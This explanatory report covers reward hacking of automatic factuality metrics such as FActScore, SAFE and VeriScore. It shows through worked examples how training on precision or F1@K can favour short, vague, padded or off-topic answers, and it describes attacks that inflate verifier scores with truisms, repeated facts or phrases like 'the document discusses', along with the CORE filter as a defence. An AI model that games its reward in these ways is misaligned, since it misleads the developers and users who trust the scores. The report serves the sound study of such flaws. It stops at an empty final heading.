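# Reward hacking of automatic factuality metrics, and the conflict between factuality, completeness and relevance

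## What automatic factuality metrics measure and how models are trained on them

An automatic factuality metric estimates how much of a language model's answer is true. Software splits the answer into short statements, looks up evidence for each one, and reports the share that the evidence supports. Researchers built these metrics to compare models, because checking long answers by hand is slow and expensive. Later they began to train models on the same scores, but a model can raise its score by giving a worse answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) describe one of their early models, which answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" with one line on his profession, immigration attorney, followed by many correct facts about immigration law.

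To see why such an answer scores well, one has to know what the metric counts.

### Checking a biography claim by claim

Most of these metrics share one design, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, call "Decompose-Then-Verify". Suppose a user asks for a biography of Marie Curie and the model writes three sentences:

> Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist, born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. She died in Paris in 1934.

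The metric first uses a language model to split each sentence into claims, which are short statements that can be checked as true or false on their own. Ideally, the model also replaces pronouns with names, such as "she" with "Marie Curie". Whole sentences are too coarse a unit to check. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

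Next comes retrieval: for each claim, a search tool fetches passages from Wikipedia or the web. A second model, the verifier, then reads the passages together with the claim and decides whether they support it. For the Curie biography the result might look like this:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie was a physicist. | supported |
| Marie Curie was a chemist. | supported |
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | supported |
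| Marie Curie was born in 1867. | supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. | supported |
| Marie Curie died in Paris. | not supported (she died at Passy, in the French Alps) |
| Marie Curie died in 1934. | supported |

Factual precision is S/T, where S is the number of claims the verifier accepts and T is the number of claims in the answer. Here it is 7/8, or 87.5%.

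The verdict is about whether a source supports a claim, and only indirectly about whether the claim is true. Min and colleagues deliberately define support relative to a body of text that the reader trusts, because sources disagree and there is no complete list of true facts. As a result, a true claim that is missing from the source counts as an error.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore, the oldest of the three metrics that matter most here, tests models on biographies and checks their facts against Wikipedia. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist mostly of specific, undisputed statements. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) describes the automatic version, which splits an answer into sentences and has a model break each sentence into facts. For each fact, it retrieves the five best-matching Wikipedia passages, using the topic and the fact together as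 the search query, then gives the passages and the fact to a verifier with the question "True or False?". A model's FActScore is its average precision over the prompts it answers, excluding those on which it declines to answer (abstention).

The score weights every fact equally, so "Marie Curie was a chemist" counts as much as a statement that she won a Nobel Prize. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the score ignores recall, or how much of the relevant information the answer contains, and that a model could score higher by abstaining more or stating fewer facts. They recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of facts alongside the score.

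In the original FActScore study, human annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant to the prompt. The published figures show that such facts stayed in the denominator, so an off-topic fact lowered the score. Annotators used the label for roughly 15% of the output of PerplexityAI, a search-assisted system that often copied search results with little bearing on the question. The automatic version has no label for irrelevance. Its verifier can only accept or reject a fact, so an off-topic fact raises the score if the retrieved passages support it.

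The released software differs from the published definition in one more way: it has a length penalty. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, explain the motive. Without a penalty, an answer consisting of one correct fact gets 100% and beats a long answer with a single slip. In the code that Min (2023) published, the software multiplies precision by a factor that depends on the number of claims T and a threshold γ, which is 10 by default:

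> factor = 1 if T > γ; otherwise factor = exp(1 − γ/T)

The Curie biography has eight claims, which gives a factor of exp(−0.25), about 0.78, and lowers its score from 87.5% to 68%. Five claims would give a factor of 0.37, and a single claim about 0.0001. An answer with ten or more claims gets no penalty, whether it has eleven or sixty. The package page, PyPI's *FActScore*, equates ten facts with roughly two sentences and notes that the penalty usually doesn't change the ranking of systems unless one of them consistently writes very short answers. That was a reasonable assumption for models that had not been trained on the score.

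SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, extended the idea beyond biographies. Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2024 together with LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, which call for answers of several paragraphs. SAFE checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia, and it has more steps. According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), after extraction a model revises each claim so that it makes sense alone, checks whether the claim is relevant, writes a search query, runs the search and gives a verdict.

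SAFE has a relevance check, but it is doubtful how much the check achieves. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that it discarded verifiable claims, and Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, still count SAFE among the metrics that credit supported claims whether or not they are relevant to the prompt.

Song and colleagues built VeriScore to improve the extraction step, which SAFE had adopted from FActScore almost unchanged. They objected that both metrics extract everything. SAFE produced claims such as "3.2 is a number" from ordinary text, and it split one statement about a museum into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place." VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which excludes advice, opinion and fiction. Each claim describes one event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify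 it. The extractor receives up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence as context, so it can resolve pronouns without a separate revision step. The claim itself then serves as the Google query.

Under that guideline, the Curie biography plausibly yields five claims instead of the eight extracted with FActScore, because "born in Warsaw in 1867" and "died in Paris in 1934" each stay whole. VeriScore counts a claim as supported only if the evidence supports every part of it, so the second claim fails because the city is wrong, even though the year is correct. Precision for the same text becomes 4/5, or 80%.

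Human raters preferred VeriScore's claim lists to SAFE's 93% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates VeriScore's advantage, because Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance check, the only step meant to remove irrelevant claims. VeriScore's extractor receives the question when there is one, but no later step checks whether a claim helps to answer it.

VeriScore marks a claim as "unsupported" if its search results either contradict it or are inconclusive. When annotators compared 320 claims with their search results, they judged 55% supported, under 3% contradicted, and the remaining 42% or so inconclusive. Most claims that VeriScore marks as unsupported are therefore ones that ten search results failed to confirm, and they may well be true.

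### F1@K, and why recall is hard

SAFE and VeriScore both try to stop short answers from winning by adding a second quantity to precision. K is a fixed number of claims that counts as enough, and the formulas are:

> P = S/T
>
> R_K = min(1, S/K)
>
> F1@K = 2 · P · R_K / (P + R_K), or 0 if S = 0

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and R_K, this stand-in for recall, so it is low when either is low. For the eight-claim version of the Curie biography with K = 20, R_K is 7/20, or 0.35, and F1@20 is 0.5. With K = 7, F1@7 is 0.93 for the same text. Once S reaches K, further supported claims do not increase R_K.

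The choice of K is a convention. SAFE bases it on the response lengths people prefer. *HalluLens* (2025) cites results in which GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. *FactAlign* (2024) uses K = 100 and, like SAFE, ends each prompt by asking for as many details as possible. For each type of task, VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the tested models.

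None of these values specifies which facts an answer needed. Measuring ordinary recall requires a list of every fact that should be in the answer, and nobody has such a list for an open question. A question about the capital of France requires one fact, but thousands of facts are relevant to the causes of the First World War, and two historians would choose different ones. Counting supported claims avoids the need for a list by treating any K of them as interchangeable. Jiang and colleagues point out that an answer with more facts does not necessarily have better recall, even when none of the facts repeats another.

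Min and colleagues give an example of an omission that a count cannot detect. A short biography of Mary I of England tells how she lost her place in the line of succession and says that she became queen, but leaves out how she regained her claim to the throne. Every statement in the biography can pass the check, so S and T do not reflect the gap, even though it is obvious to a reader.

One remedy is to build the missing list of what an answer should contain. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) calls a predefined number of claims a coarse heuristic and instead measures the share of relevant facts from a background collection of texts that the answer includes. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) also builds reference facts from outside sources and weights them by relevance and importance; by that measure, current models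 do much better on precision than on recall. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses a rubric, a checklist written for one question, and contradicting an item lowers the score more than omitting it. In each case a person or a model has to decide what matters enough to go on the list, but people can at least inspect the result.

### Four properties of an answer

In this report, precision is S/T. Detail level is S, the number of supported claims, regardless of topic. Coverage, or completeness, is the share of the information called for by the question that appears in the answer. Relevance is whether a claim, or the answer as a whole, addresses the question.

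If the Curie biography were instead a response to the question "What did Marie Curie win her two Nobel Prizes for?", its precision would still be 87.5% and its detail level would still be 7. Its coverage would be zero, because the answer requires two reasons and the biography includes neither. Its relevance would be poor, because only two of the seven supported claims even mention the prizes. The other five are filler claims, which are true statements that do not address the question.

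By comparison, a one-sentence answer could say that she won the first prize for research on radiation and the second for discovering polonium and radium. Its three claims are all correct and fully answer the question, but at K = 20 it scores 0.26, while the biography scores 0.5. An evaluator would surely set a lower K for questions this narrow. At K = 3 the short answer ranks first with 1.0, but the biography still scores 0.93 even though it doesn't answer the question.

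### From score to training signal

A factuality score becomes a training signal when developers use it to choose which of a model's answers to make more likely. There are two common ways to do this.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) works from fixed pairs. Developers collect several answers to each question, score them, and keep a higher-scoring one as "chosen" and a lower-scoring one as "rejected". Training then makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, as the baseline. For a question x, a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, the quantity that training pushes down is:

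> loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β · log[π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives to an answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability the reference model gives to it, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability and the rejected one loses it. The number β controls how far the model moves from the reference model, because with a large β, a small shift is enough to bring the loss close to zero. The formula does not include the reason an answer was chosen, so if the chosen answer was both more accurate and shorter, the pair pushes the model towards both accuracy and brevity.

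Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of online reinforcement learning, in which the current model writes the answers used for training. It produces a group of answers to each question, and a reward function scores each one. In the version Chen and colleagues use, the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. If four answers earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.7 and the differences are +0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1. The update raises the probability of the words in the first answer and lowers that of the words in the last two, within a limit on how much one step may change. The model then writes new answers and the process repeats, so whatever distinguishes the higher-scoring answers becomes more common in the answers used for later updates. DPO on fixed pairs lacks this feedback because its training answers stay the same as the model changes.

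Developers often add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model's behaviour. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and training then maximises

> average reward − β · KL(current model ‖ starting model)

The KL penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point, regardless of direction, so it only weakly discourages exaggerating habits the starting model already has in mild form. If the starting model gives a terse reply one time in ten, always giving one adds ln 10, or about 2.3, units of KL per answer. With β = 0.01, that lowers the reward by only 0.023, which a gain of three percentage points in precision would more than offset.

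The claim-checking metrics of 2023 and 2024 are still the usual source of such rewards. Chen and colleagues rewrote VeriScore to run fast enough for online training and based their reward on its counts of supported and total claims. *FARCA* (2026) also turns verdicts on single facts into rewards, and gives more weight to verdicts that clearly depend on the evidence. Three of the five training methods that Amatya and colleagues re-ran in 2026 score claims extracted from long answers. Evaluations still use the same formulas, though the models doing the checking are far stronger than those of 2023. *FactCorrector* (2026) defines precision and F1@K as above, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, now run with GPT-5, as its main metric.

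Reward hacking means raising the score used in training without achieving what the score was meant to measure. A model can do this without intending to. GRPO and DPO make high-scoring answers more common, so if some answers score well because they are brief or drift to easier topics, the model learns to produce more answers like them. The training score rises whether or not the answers have improved, so detecting reward hacking requires a second measurement that was not used in training, such as a count of supported claims, a relevance judgement or a human reader's assessment.

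## Why a precision score can reward short, vague or off-topic answers

Suppose a user asks a model about the career of a little-known Victorian bridge engineer. The model has a few reliable facts about him, some less certain ones, and beyond those it can only guess. It also has plenty of reliable facts about bridges in general. Here are four answers it could write:

- A makes 5 claims about the engineer, each 95% likely to be true.
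- B makes the same 5 claims and adds 10 more details of his career, each 70% likely to be true.
- C repeats all of B and adds 10 guesses about his career, each 40% likely to be true.
- D makes the 5 claims of A and adds 10 well-known facts about bridges, each 99% likely to be true.

Assume for now that the verifier accepts every true claim and rejects every false one. The expected number of supported claims is then the sum of the probabilities, which for B is 5 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.70 = 11.75. With K = 20, the scores are:

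| Answer | Claims (T) | Expected supported claims (S) | Precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5 safe claims | 5 | 4.75 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| B: A plus 10 likely details | 15 | 11.75 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| C: B plus 10 guesses | 25 | 15.75 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| D: A plus 10 facts about bridges | 15 | 14.65 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

A scores higher than B on precision alone, even though B gives the user seven more true facts about the engineer. F1@20 corrects this and ranks B and C well above A. But D has the highest score in both columns, even though a reader learns no more about the engineer from D than from A.

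The last column applies the F1 formula to expected counts, which in general only approximates the expected F1. When S is no larger than K, F1@K simplifies to 2S/(T + K), which is linear in S. The two values are therefore equal for A, B and D, which have too few claims for S to exceed 20. S could exceed 20 for C, but rarely would, so the approximation there is still very good.

### When an extra claim raises the score

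Adding a claim with probability p of being true changes expected precision from S/T to (S + p)/(T + 1). The new value is higher exactly when p is greater than S/T, the answer's current precision, whether or not the claim helps to answer the question. A claim that is 90% likely to be true would therefore lower the expected precision of A and raise that of C.

Leaving out a claim doesn't lower the score, because a missing claim appears in neither S nor T. The answer with the highest expected precision therefore contains only the claim most likely to be supported. A simple way to smooth the score is to divide by T + 1 instead of T. This lowers the scores of very short answers the most, but it doesn't change the order here. D still scores highest at 0.92, followed by A at 0.79 and B at 0.73.

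F1@K sets a much lower threshold. While S is below K, a claim raises F1@K if p > S/(T + K), which is half the current F1 and so never more than 50%. For B the threshold is 34%, so the ten guesses in C raise the score from 0.67 to 0.70, although on average six of them are false. With K = 10, B would score about 0.88 and C about 0.77, so a smaller K removes the incentive to guess. But it doesn't penalize the facts about bridges in D, which would then score 0.99.

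### Vague claims

A vague claim is at least as likely to be true as the specific claim it replaces, because the specific claim implies it. For example, anyone born in London was also born in England. Both count as one claim when precision is calculated, so replacing the specific claim with the vague one never lowers expected precision and usually raises it. If the ten details in B were vague enough that each was 90% likely to be true instead of 70%, precision would rise from 0.78 to 0.92 and F1@20 from 0.67 to 0.79.

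Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, propose a way to measure what the reader loses. They ask how far a claim narrows down the set of people it could describe:

> information = 1 − log(number of people who fit the claim) / log(number of all people)

Counts from Wikidata, a public database of facts, give "born in London" a score of about 0.39 and "born in England" about 0.28. "Is a person" scores zero, yet it would count as a full supported claim in S.

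Being vague is often the right choice, and Goren and colleagues recommend it for uncertain claims. Their method replaces each low-confidence claim with the most specific version that clears a confidence threshold. They tested it on five models, including GPT-5.2, and compared it with deleting the uncertain claims. With their method, the area under the curve of error rate against information retained was 21% smaller on average for biographies and 13% smaller for LongFact prompts. Human and model judges also generally preferred the rewritten answers to the originals.

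Precision also rises when a model is vague about something it could have stated specifically. If a model is 95% sure of London and 99% sure of England, writing "England" increases expected precision but gives the reader less information. This has a limit, because a claim can be too vague to check. Song and colleagues describe a claim that a systematic review on nicotine appeared in a certain journal in 2019. Their annotators could not verify it from the search results because it didn't identify the review.

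### All-or-nothing rewards

One alternative is to give a reward of 1 if every claim in the answer is supported and 0 otherwise. Binary RAR, a reward for online reinforcement learning, belongs to this family. If the claims are independent, the expected reward is the product of their probabilities:

| Answer | Calculation | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95⁵ | 0.77 |
| B | 0.95⁵ × 0.70¹⁰ | 0.02 |
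| C | 0.95⁵ × 0.70¹⁰ × 0.40¹⁰ | 0.000002 |
| D | 0.95⁵ × 0.99¹⁰ | 0.70 |

Every additional claim multiplies the reward by a number no greater than 1, so no claim can raise it. Filler no longer brings a gain, and D falls below A. However, this reward penalises length far more severely than precision does. B keeps 82% of A's precision but only 3% of its all-or-nothing reward. If something else in training pushes the model towards longer answers, adding filler still loses far less reward than any other way of lengthening them.

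An empty answer gets a perfect score under this rule because it contains no unsupported claims. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) show how much this can matter with a current model. They had GPT-6 Luna search for evidence and answer 60 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. A filter then deleted claims that matched the evidence poorly. They used other questions to set the filter's threshold so that a filtered answer would have a chosen probability of containing no unsupported claims.

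Without the filter, 65% of the answers were fully supported. At the strictest setting, a 95% target, only 17% of the questions still had an answer containing at least one claim, and 89% of those answers were fully supported. The test counts empty answers as fully supported, which brings the overall rate to about 98%. The exact percentages, including the 17%, are uncertain because the sample is small and GPT-6 Luna judged its own claims. Those judgements determined both the filter's threshold and the support figures.

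*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes reporting the share of non-empty answers and checking whether an answer contains enough correct information to resolve the question, a check that an empty answer fails.

### A real limit and a fault of measurement

The four answers illustrate two separate conflicts. A, B and C differ in how far the model goes beyond its most reliable knowledge. Given its knowledge of the engineer, the model can't produce an answer as detailed as B and as precise as A. Changing the metric doesn't remove this limit; it only changes which balance of detail and precision gets the highest score.

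GPT-4o's biographies show the same pattern. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* reports that their precision fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, about 89.5% of the claims in the extra 400 words were correct. Most readers who wanted a full biography would accept that, but adding those claims to the 100-word answer lowers its precision.

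*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* supports the explanation that, as an answer gets longer, the model uses up its most reliable facts and moves on to weaker ones. In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote about 400 words on one part of a person's life, or about 200 words on each of two parts. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with one topic per answer and 88.3% with two. The prompt requested both topics, but the same effect could reward a model for drifting off the question. For example, a model that has run out of reliable facts about an engineer could score higher by adding reliable facts about bridges than by continuing to write about the engineer.

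Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained a model to move along this curve on request. They gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, a prompt that asks for a biography and states how confident the model should be in what it writes. To build the training data, they had Mistral write biographies without restriction. GPT-4 split each biography into facts, and Mistral rated each fact by how strongly it favoured the answer "True" over "False". Gong and colleagues then deleted the least certain facts one at a time until the biography's FActScore precision reached a target, and GPT-4 joined the remaining facts into a paragraph. Targets from 10% to 100% gave 3,302 training examples.

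They tested the model on 183 other people. The figures are the percentages of biographies that reached the target:

| Method | 80% target | 90% target | 100% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about confidence | 15.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Instruction, no training | 14.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Instruction and training | 18.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

At the strictest setting, 23.6% of the trained model's outputs contained only verified facts, while none of the untrained model's did. The trained model met the 100% target more often than the looser 90% target, probably because it wrote far fewer facts when told to include only facts it was certain of, which made it much easier to avoid errors.

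Gong and colleagues plot curves in which the number of facts falls as precision rises. At a precision of about 0.9, the trained model's answers contain somewhat more facts than the prompted model's, so training improved the trade-off, though they concede that the gap is not large. They also define informativeness inconsistently, in one place as the number of supported facts relative to length and in another as the number of all facts, correct or not. Neither definition considers relevance, so the curves don't show whether a biography with more facts is fuller or just padded.

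D's higher score, by contrast, comes from a fault in the measurement rather than from any knowledge about the engineer, and a better metric can remove that fault. Suppose an evaluator credits only claims about the engineer but still counts all 15 claims in T. D's precision then falls from 0.98 to 0.32 and its F1@20 from 0.84 to 0.27, the lowest of the four. The scores of A, B and C stay the same, so the choice between them does too. To improve on that choice, the model needs more knowledge, a search tool or a better sense of which of its facts are reliable.

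### What the example assumes

Only the all-or-nothing calculation requires the claims to be independent. The expected value of S is the sum of the probabilities even if errors occur together. If they do, B's chance of being entirely correct is higher than 0.02, but it cannot exceed 0.70, the probability of each of its less certain details. Independence looks like a fair approximation for GPT-4o's biographies. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* found a correlation of only about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims, and almost none between claims further apart. But the paper subtracts each biography's own error rate when it calculates this correlation, so it would miss a mistake that makes claims false throughout a biography, such as confusing two people with the same name.

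The example also assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that claims given a 70% chance are true 70% of the time. A model that deliberately chooses between A and B needs something close to this. The untrained Mistral apparently did not have it in a usable form, since asking for 90% confidence slightly reduced the share of biographies that reached 90% precision. Reinforcement learning can work without calibration, as long as some kinds of claims earn higher scores on average than others.

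The least realistic assumption is that the verifier is perfect. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* compared three verifiers with the majority judgment of human annotators on 786 facts from biographies. FActScore agreed with the annotators 70% of the time, SAFE 84%, and the paper's own method, BAFE, which tries Wikipedia first and then Google, 89%. If a verifier misjudged one claim in ten at random, the four answers would keep their order on both metrics, and D would still lead with a precision of 0.88 and an F1@20 of 0.76.

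In practice, however, a checker's errors depend on the evidence it uses. In one case, FActScore rejected a true statement about who directed a film because the fact was on the film's Wikipedia page, not the actor's. A checker limited to the engineer's page might reject general facts about bridges for the same reason, which would accidentally discourage filler. A checker that searches the web would almost always accept those facts, but it might reject true but obscure details of the engineer's career.

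### Why more optimisation widens the gap

A flaw that rarely affects the ranking of ordinary models can become the main problem once a model is trained on the score. BAFE leaves out SAFE's relevance check, partly because it found no completely irrelevant statements in the responses. That may well be sensible for evaluating GPT-4o. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the general danger that a score can track the real goal on the starting model's behaviour but stop tracking it when training optimises the score.

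The bridge example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the starting model writes answers like B 98% of the time and answers like D 2% of the time, and training maximises average F1@20 minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller β allows stronger optimisation:

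| Training | Share of answers like D | Average F1@20 | Supported claims about the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.67 | 11.6 |
| β = 0.1 | 10% | 0.69 | 11.1 |
| β = 0.05 | 36% | 0.73 | 9.2 |
| β = 0.02 | 99% | 0.84 | 4.8 |

The score rises at every step, while the amount of useful information falls by more than half.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that it is usually unsafe to leave relevance out of the score and treat factuality as a narrower goal. They call a training reward unhackable if increasing it can never reduce the true reward. If a model can adopt any behaviour, including random mixtures, this is possible only when one of the two rewards is constant. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) studies an agent that divides limited resources among several attributes and proves that, if optimisation converges, any attribute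 missing from the score ends at its minimum. An answer has limited space too, so relevance could suffer in the same way, although real training usually stops long before convergence.

An imperfect score doesn't always cause harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a scorer that adds the same constant to every answer's true value. Its scores are wrong but still rank the answers correctly, so optimising them does no damage. Errors matter when they favour answers that the model can actually produce. If the starting model wrote answers like D once in 10,000 times, training with β = 0.05 would raise their share to just 0.3%.

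## Deliberate attempts to inflate factuality scores

Jiang and colleagues tried to raise FActScore with text that contains almost no information. They wrote statements so vague that they are true of anyone, and repeated one safe fact in different words. For example, a biography of Joe Biden that states ten times that he is a human can get a perfect score.

Language models write trivial, repetitive text on request. When prompted for something "tautological, obviously true and easily verifiable" about the French footballer Adil Rami, with the same fact repeated in paraphrase, a model described him as a professional football player, part of a football squad and a player in a football league.

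No developer would use that prompt, so Jiang and colleagues also trained models to write this way when a user asks for an ordinary biography. They wrote sample texts about five people by hand. Some contain only obvious statements, such as "Song Kang has a name", while others repeat a single fact, such as twenty sentences to the effect that Kalki Koechlin is Indian. Mistral-7B then wrote similar texts about hundreds of other people, and the researchers fine-tuned Mistral and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to imitate them. The table gives the scores in percent for biographies of people held back for testing, with and without CORE, the filter that the paper proposes:

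| Text | FActScore | FActScore with CORE | SAFE | SAFE with CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary biography | 54.0 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0 | 36.2 | 84.8 | 29.6 |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0 | 21.9 | 80.6 | 14.5 |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2 | 0.7 | 70.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4 | 5.4 | 36.0 | 4.4 |

Without the filter, GPT-2's obvious statements scored 28 points higher on FActScore than Mistral's ordinary biographies. Repetition worked badly for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce at least one true fact about a person before it can repeat it. SAFE's relevance check gave little protection, since a statement like "Adil Rami exists" is about Adil Rami. The gains were smaller where ordinary answers already scored well. On culture and entertainment topics, obvious facts raised Mistral's FActScore from 81.5% to 88.7%, and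 on medical questions they raised its SAFE score by only 0.2 points.

Another experiment shows that padding can hide errors. Jiang and colleagues extracted the supported claims from ordinary biographies and had GPT-3.5 falsify each one with a probability of one half. GPT-4o merged the claims into a new text, and the researchers appended sentences from the tuned models. With fewer than ten of these sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals. For example, if five of ten claims are false, precision is 50%, and adding ten truisms raises it to 75%. With CORE, the corrupted versions never scored higher than the originals.

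### How the CORE filter works

After a metric extracts the claims, CORE selects a subset for the verifier to check. The score becomes the share of that subset that the verifier accepts.

The main restriction is that no claim in the subset may entail another. "Marie Curie was a chemist" entails "Marie Curie was a scientist", so only one can count. CORE also requires a minimum share of the selected claims to follow from the sentences they were extracted from, because extraction sometimes produces claims that are not in the answer.

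Each claim then gets a weight that depends on how surprising it is. The comparison is with "bleached" claims, which are true of almost anyone the metric might be used on. For biographies there are nine, including "is a person", "breathes", "exists" and "somebody knows" the person. A language model estimates the probability P(c | h) of a claim c given a bleached claim h, and the weight is the lowest surprise over all the bleached claims:

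> w(c) = min over h of [−log P(c | h)]

A claim that follows from any bleached claim should have a weight of about zero. CORE uses a second model to catch such claims and subtracts a small constant from every weight, which makes theirs negative. Finally, an integer program, an optimisation in which each claim is either in or out, finds the permitted subset with the highest total weight:

> maximise Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is 1 if claim i is in and 0 if it is out
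>
> subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever one of the claims i and j entails the other

Suppose a short text on Marie Curie yields the five claims below. The probabilities are made up for illustration.

| Claim | Highest P(c \| h) | Weight | Selected | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was a person. | 1 | below 0 | no | supported |
| Marie Curie was a scientist. | 0.05 | 3.0 | no | supported |
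| Marie Curie worked in chemistry. | 0.02 | 3.9 | no | supported |
| Marie Curie was a chemist. | 0.01 | 4.6 | yes | supported |
| Marie Curie died in Paris. | 0.005 | 5.3 | yes | not supported |

CORE drops the first claim because its negative weight would lower the total. The next three are linked by entailment, so CORE keeps only the one with the highest weight. It also keeps the claim about Paris, which conflicts with none of the others. Ordinary precision is 4/5 (80%), but precision with CORE is 1/2 (50%). Ten more paraphrases of "was a chemist" would raise ordinary precision to 93% and leave precision with CORE at 50%.

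The weights also discourage a model from listing every possible answer to a question it can't answer. If an answer claims that a coin landed heads and also that it landed tails, one must be right, which gives a precision of 50%. But if the extractor also produces the combined claim that the coin landed both heads and tails, it is so improbable that CORE selects it over the two separate claims, and the score falls to zero.

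### What the filter leaves open

CORE uses the weights only to select claims, and then counts every selected claim equally. A dull claim that no bleached claim entails, such as "Adil Rami has eaten in a restaurant", could therefore count as much as the name of his club.

CORE also does little to filter out true, informative claims that are irrelevant to the question. Answer D in the earlier example contains ten facts about bridges. They are all different, and knowing that the engineer is a person doesn't make any of them more likely, so CORE would keep them and D's precision would stay high.

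Jiang and colleagues offer an optional relevance weight for such cases. A language model judges whether the sentence a claim came from is relevant, and if it isn't, the claim's weight is set to 0. Selecting the facts about bridges then no longer raises the program's score. But the judgement covers the whole sentence, so a model being scored could get filler past the check by attaching it to a relevant statement. None of the attacks in the paper used off-topic facts, so its experiments don't show how well the relevance weight works.

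The CORE filter can also lower the scores of ordinary answers. On medical questions scored with SAFE, it reduced Mistral's normal score from 83.4% to 71.3%, a much larger drop than on biographies. The tuned models had also learned to write obvious or repetitive text in general, not text designed to get past CORE, so a model trained directly against the filtered score might find other weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues concede that CORE may not stop every attack.

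### Phrases that contain no facts

CORE's attacks use true statements, which the verifier correctly accepts. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, instead attacked the verifier itself. They studied metrics that score a summary against its source document, usually between 0 and 1. To find phrases that might inflate the score, they looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the highest-scoring fifth of summaries for each metric. These included "the document" and "document discusses".

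They then tested the fragment "the document discusses" and a full sentence asserting that the summary is consistent with the document. Neither contains any information about the document's subject. The six metrics were:

- QuestEval, which generates questions and compares the answers;
- SummaC-Conv, which uses a model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another;
- UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, which are models trained specifically for evaluation;
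- ChatGPT-DA, which simply asks GPT-4o-mini to rate the summary's consistency.

Replacing the whole summary with one of these phrases raised the average score by more than 0.2 for SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Appending a phrase to the summary raised it by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's factual errors. In one example, which Ramprasad and Wallace say they picked for effect, MiniCheck gave 0.005 to an unsupported claim that water has "structural memory". Adding "The document discusses" raised the score to 0.49.

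The phrases hardly changed ChatGPT-DA's scores, which reliably rose when summaries were corrected. The phrases didn't inflate QuestEval's scores either, but those scores also failed to rise after factual corrections, so their stability is not good evidence that the metric works. ChatGPT-DA's weakness is that it relies partly on GPT-4o-mini's prior knowledge. When Ramprasad and Wallace gave it documents altered to contradict well-known facts, it scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unaltered documents.

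Ramprasad and Wallace argue that people use these metrics as if they worked for any document and summary. This is their reply to the objection that "the document discusses" isn't a summary and that nobody built the metrics to handle such input. The reply is even stronger when the metric serves as a reward, because a model in training can write anything. Such phrases may not raise scores on claim-based metrics. VeriScore, for instance, extracts only verifiable claims, so it would probably discard the phrase before verification.

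In another test, closer to the problem of filler, they added an irrelevant sentence from the source document to summaries that contained errors. The errors remained, but the scores from every metric except QuestEval and ChatGPT-DA rose disproportionately, in many cases by at least as much as when the errors were corrected.

### Whether newer verifiers resist

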